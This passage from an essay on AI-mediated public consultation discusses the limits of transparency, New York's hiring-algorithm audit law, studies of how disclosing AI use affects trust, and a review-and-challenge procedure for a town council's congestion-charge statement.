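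Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), list ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms accountable. Several concern power rather than technology. If the people who see a fault can't make anyone act on it, disclosure achieves little and may leave them more cynical. An organisation can also hide something important by releasing a huge amount of material around it. Even people who can see inside a system may not understand it, because they often learn how a system works by changing it and observing the result. The town's reviewers would therefore learn more from a day of re-running the system with changed inputs than from a month of reading the log.

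Ananny and Crawford argue that publication is not enough, though they are sometimes read as opposing it. The resident needed the log to find the discarded draft, but she had no way to make the council answer before Monday.

### New York's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 is an unusually clear test of whether a duty to publish works. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

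The audit compares selection rates. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law requires employers to publish these ratios but does not set a minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so the others did not necessarily break it. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is hiding something, uses no such tool or has concluded that its tool isn't covered, a state the researchers called "null compliance".

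The New York State Comptroller reported in an audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), that the city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, and had received two in about two years. The auditors also made test calls about the law to the city's helpline, and most did not reach the right department.

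Applicants rarely know that software rejected them or that they could complain, so the small number of complaints is little evidence of how well employers behaved. The town would have the same problem if it relied on residents to notice that a draft was missing. Its one advantage over New York is that everyone knows the consultation took place and that the council owes them a log. To keep that advantage, the council should publish a statement whenever it withholds an item, saying what is missing and why.

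### What disclosure does to trust

Organisers may also fear that being open about their use of AI will deter participants. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch tested this in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Some respondents read about deliberation in which AI did tasks such as moderating, and others read about humans doing the same tasks. People were less willing to take part in the AI version and expected it to be of lower quality. The gap was smaller among those who saw AI as beneficial to society, so an AI mediator could attract a group that differs from the local population.

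Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found a similar effect in work settings. In 13 experiments reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), people had less trust in managers, professors, analysts and others who disclosed that they had used AI. This gives an organisation a reason not to disclose, but staying silent is risky because trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

Both studies tested the effect of telling people only that AI was involved. Neither gave people a log, a list of drafts or a way to object, so they can't show whether a fuller record would restore the lost trust. They suggest that a label alone is the worst option for the town, because it lowers trust and gives residents nothing to check. A council also shouldn't treat a rise in trust as the aim, because if the mediator has left out low-income commuters, a good disclosure should make people trust the statement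 less.

### Deterrence and a few expert readers

One good argument for publication is that a record can change behaviour even if hardly anyone reads it, because officials know that somebody might. Members of the US interest-rate committee behaved differently once they knew that transcripts of their meetings would be published, even with a five-year delay.

The strength of the deterrent depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose outsiders examine one consultation in 20 and would notice a slanted prompt 80% of the time. The chance of being caught is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. A council that weighs only its own gains and losses will be deterred if its loss from being caught would be more than 1/0.04, or 25 times, its gain from the slant. If a reviewer examines every consultation, the loss only has to be more than 1.25 times the gain. A town's log doesn't attract economists and journalists from all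 over the world, as the interest-rate committee's transcripts do, so the town has to arrange its own scrutiny.

The second reply is that a few experts can read the disclosures on behalf of everyone else. Most people never check the safety data for a medicine, but they benefit because some people do. Similarly, researchers used the public prompt template to trace Grok's lean on abortion, and experts have also read the Habermas Machine's data.

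*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) used that data to ask whether vague statements help a divided group to agree. The researchers treat a text as ambiguous if people disagree about what it would mean in practice. To measure this, they have language models play a varied set of raters and judge whether a text would support or rule out particular actions. The more the raters disagree, the higher the ambiguity score. "The charge should be fair to everyone" would probably score higher than "care workers on early shifts should pay half".

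The researchers scored the ambiguity of about 70 Habermas Machine statements on each of eight topics, and looked at groups that had started with at least one supporter and one opponent. As ambiguity rose, the share of participants who strongly agreed fell significantly, while more were neutral or agreed only slightly. The share who disagreed hardly changed.

They found much the same in four sets of public data from Polis, on ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria. Here they measured bridging, the lower of a statement's agreement rates in two opposing groups, so a statement that 80% of one group and 40% of the other support scores 0.4. Ambiguous statements did not score reliably higher in any of the four sets.

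The simulated raters matched human ones only moderately, with a correlation of 0.48 on 20 university speech policies. The researchers did not check them against people on the Habermas Machine or Polis data, and did not account for the length of the statements. The finding is still useful to anyone who runs a mediator, since a system that looks for the widest support might be expected to drift towards vague wording. Researchers outside DeepMind's team could study this question because the team had released its data.

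*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* repeated its main comparison on data from the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly, but had to drop two parts of the analysis because the public data does not include participants' political leanings. There are good privacy reasons to withhold this information, but outside researchers cannot run those tests without it.

These examples only partly support the reply about expert readers. The Habermas Machine is famous, its data is easy to reuse, and researchers can publish papers about it. Few researchers would gain anything from studying the log of one town's deliberation on a congestion charge. The study of ambiguity also came out two years after the original paper, which is quick for research but far too late for a council that votes next month.

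Common formats would help experts read more of what is published. If 100 councils published logs with the same fields, a researcher could write one program to count dropped drafts in all of them. Shared code helps too, and outside developers have packaged a version of Jigsaw's tools as *cosla-sensemaking-tools*. But Weinberg notes that AI tools for deliberation, unlike voting technology, have no international standard or certification.

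### Recording accepted and rejected framings

A short record of what people decided is often more useful than a long record of what the software did. The record that Helming and Marsh recommend is part of a procedure they published in 2026, because much existing guidance tells officials to check AI outputs without saying what to look for. The procedure has seven steps, and the town could apply them as follows:

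1. Decide whether the procedure applies. It does if the output could affect the goal, whose interests count, or which options people consider. A group statement clearly qualifies, while copying figures into a table probably doesn't.
2. Name one owner, who answers for how the council uses the mediator, and another person to check the owner's work.
3. Make sure that both know the likely problems, such as a model that tells officials what they want to hear.
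4. Have the owner challenge the drafts. The owner could ask for a statement from the point of view of a shop owner, then of a shift worker, and could also talk to people without showing them the drafts first.
5. Keep a short record of what the mediator contributed, what the owner accepted or doubted, and which other framings the owner considered.
6. Have the second person read the record before the statement goes any further, and send it back if there is no sign of a real challenge.
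7. Meet from time to time to look at a sample of statements and records together.

In their worked example, the official writes down who is affected by congestion and what each group wants before opening the chatbot, then marks anything that appears later as an addition. The town's owner could make such a list from the submissions, so that the checker can see whether the mediator or the owner changed the account of who is affected and what they want.

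The record for the congestion charge might look like this:

| Framing | Where it came from | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less traffic | 15 of the 16 drafts | Accepted, but moved to the second paragraph | Many residents wrote about queues |
| Cost to low-income commuters | Eight submissions and one draft | Accepted as the opening | More than five residents raised it |
| Good for local shops | Three drafts | Rejected | Only one submission mentions shops |
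| Better buses instead of a charge | Six submissions, no drafts | Sent to councillors as a separate option | The drafts assumed that the charge would go ahead |

A resident can read this in a minute and disagree with any line without understanding temperature or seeds. A reviewer can also use the third line to decide where to look, since a framing that appears in three drafts but only one submission may come from the model.

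Helming and Marsh also describe how the check can fail. In rubber-stamping, the second person approves the record without a meaningful review and can't name any alternative that the owner considered. To prevent this, they propose refusing approval unless the record shows the prompts, the checks and what changed as a result. At the end of their example, a team reviews six briefs about traffic and notices a pattern that no single brief would have revealed, which is that the chatbot usually starts with congestion pricing, sometimes even when the prompt mentioned fairness.

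That scene is fictional, and Helming and Marsh do not report a trial of the procedure. An owner under pressure could also fill in the table afterwards with reasons that sound good. AlgorithmWatch asks whether documentation changes behaviour or just creates paperwork, and the answer probably depends on whether anyone outside the office compares the table with the log. An outsider might find that 15 drafts had the same framing when the table records eight, a discrepancy that the second official missed or let through.

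### Conditions that make a record usable

The town's imaginary failure had specific causes. Nobody had the job of reading the log, the vote came too soon, and the resident who found a fault had no right to an answer. The council can deal with each of these in the rules it announces at the start:

1. It names a reviewer, pays for the work out of the consultation budget and gives the reviewer access to the full log. The campaigns for and against the charge each name an auditor as well, as they would under tiered access.
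2. It publishes the proposed statement, the drafts and the table of framings at least four weeks before the vote.
3. For the first two weeks, any participant can challenge the statement because it omits or misrepresents a point, or because the council departed from its announced procedure.
4. In the third week, the council answers every challenge in writing. It either changes the statement or explains why not.
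5. In the last week, councillors receive the statement together with the reviewer's findings and any challenges that remain unresolved.

Weinberg similarly argues that organisers should return AI-written summaries to participants for correction before decision-makers see them. Participants are less likely to notice a model run missing from the log than an error in a summary, so the reviewer should concentrate on the procedure.

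The rules also need to specify what happens when someone finds a fault. If the mediator broke the rule about concerns raised by at least five residents, the rules could require the council to add the missing concern or also send councillors the best alternative draft. If the contractor changed the model without permission, the council could withhold part of the fee, as the Department of Energy can. Weinberg found that public bodies routinely waive their audit rights or exercise them poorly. A fixed consequence makes that harder, because an official would have to break a rule publicly to ignore a finding.

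Opponents of the charge might use challenges to delay it. The council can limit this by grouping identical challenges, accepting them only on the announced grounds, and keeping to the date of the vote unless the reviewer finds a serious departure from the procedure. Four weeks is a serious delay in an emergency, but a town that has spent months consulting on a traffic charge can usually wait that long. For a small consultation about a playground, one reviewer working for an afternoon might be enough.

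The council should also publish how people used the record: how many challenges it received, how many led to a change and how many hours the reviewer spent. If there were no challenges, the statement may have been good or nobody may have checked. To learn how much a lack of challenges means, the council could hold a rehearsal with invented submissions, in which an independent person hides a few faults in the log, such as a missing draft, an altered sentence or a change of model halfway through. If the reviewer and a group of volunteers find only one fault in five, a lack of challenges to a real log is poor evidence that the log is sound.
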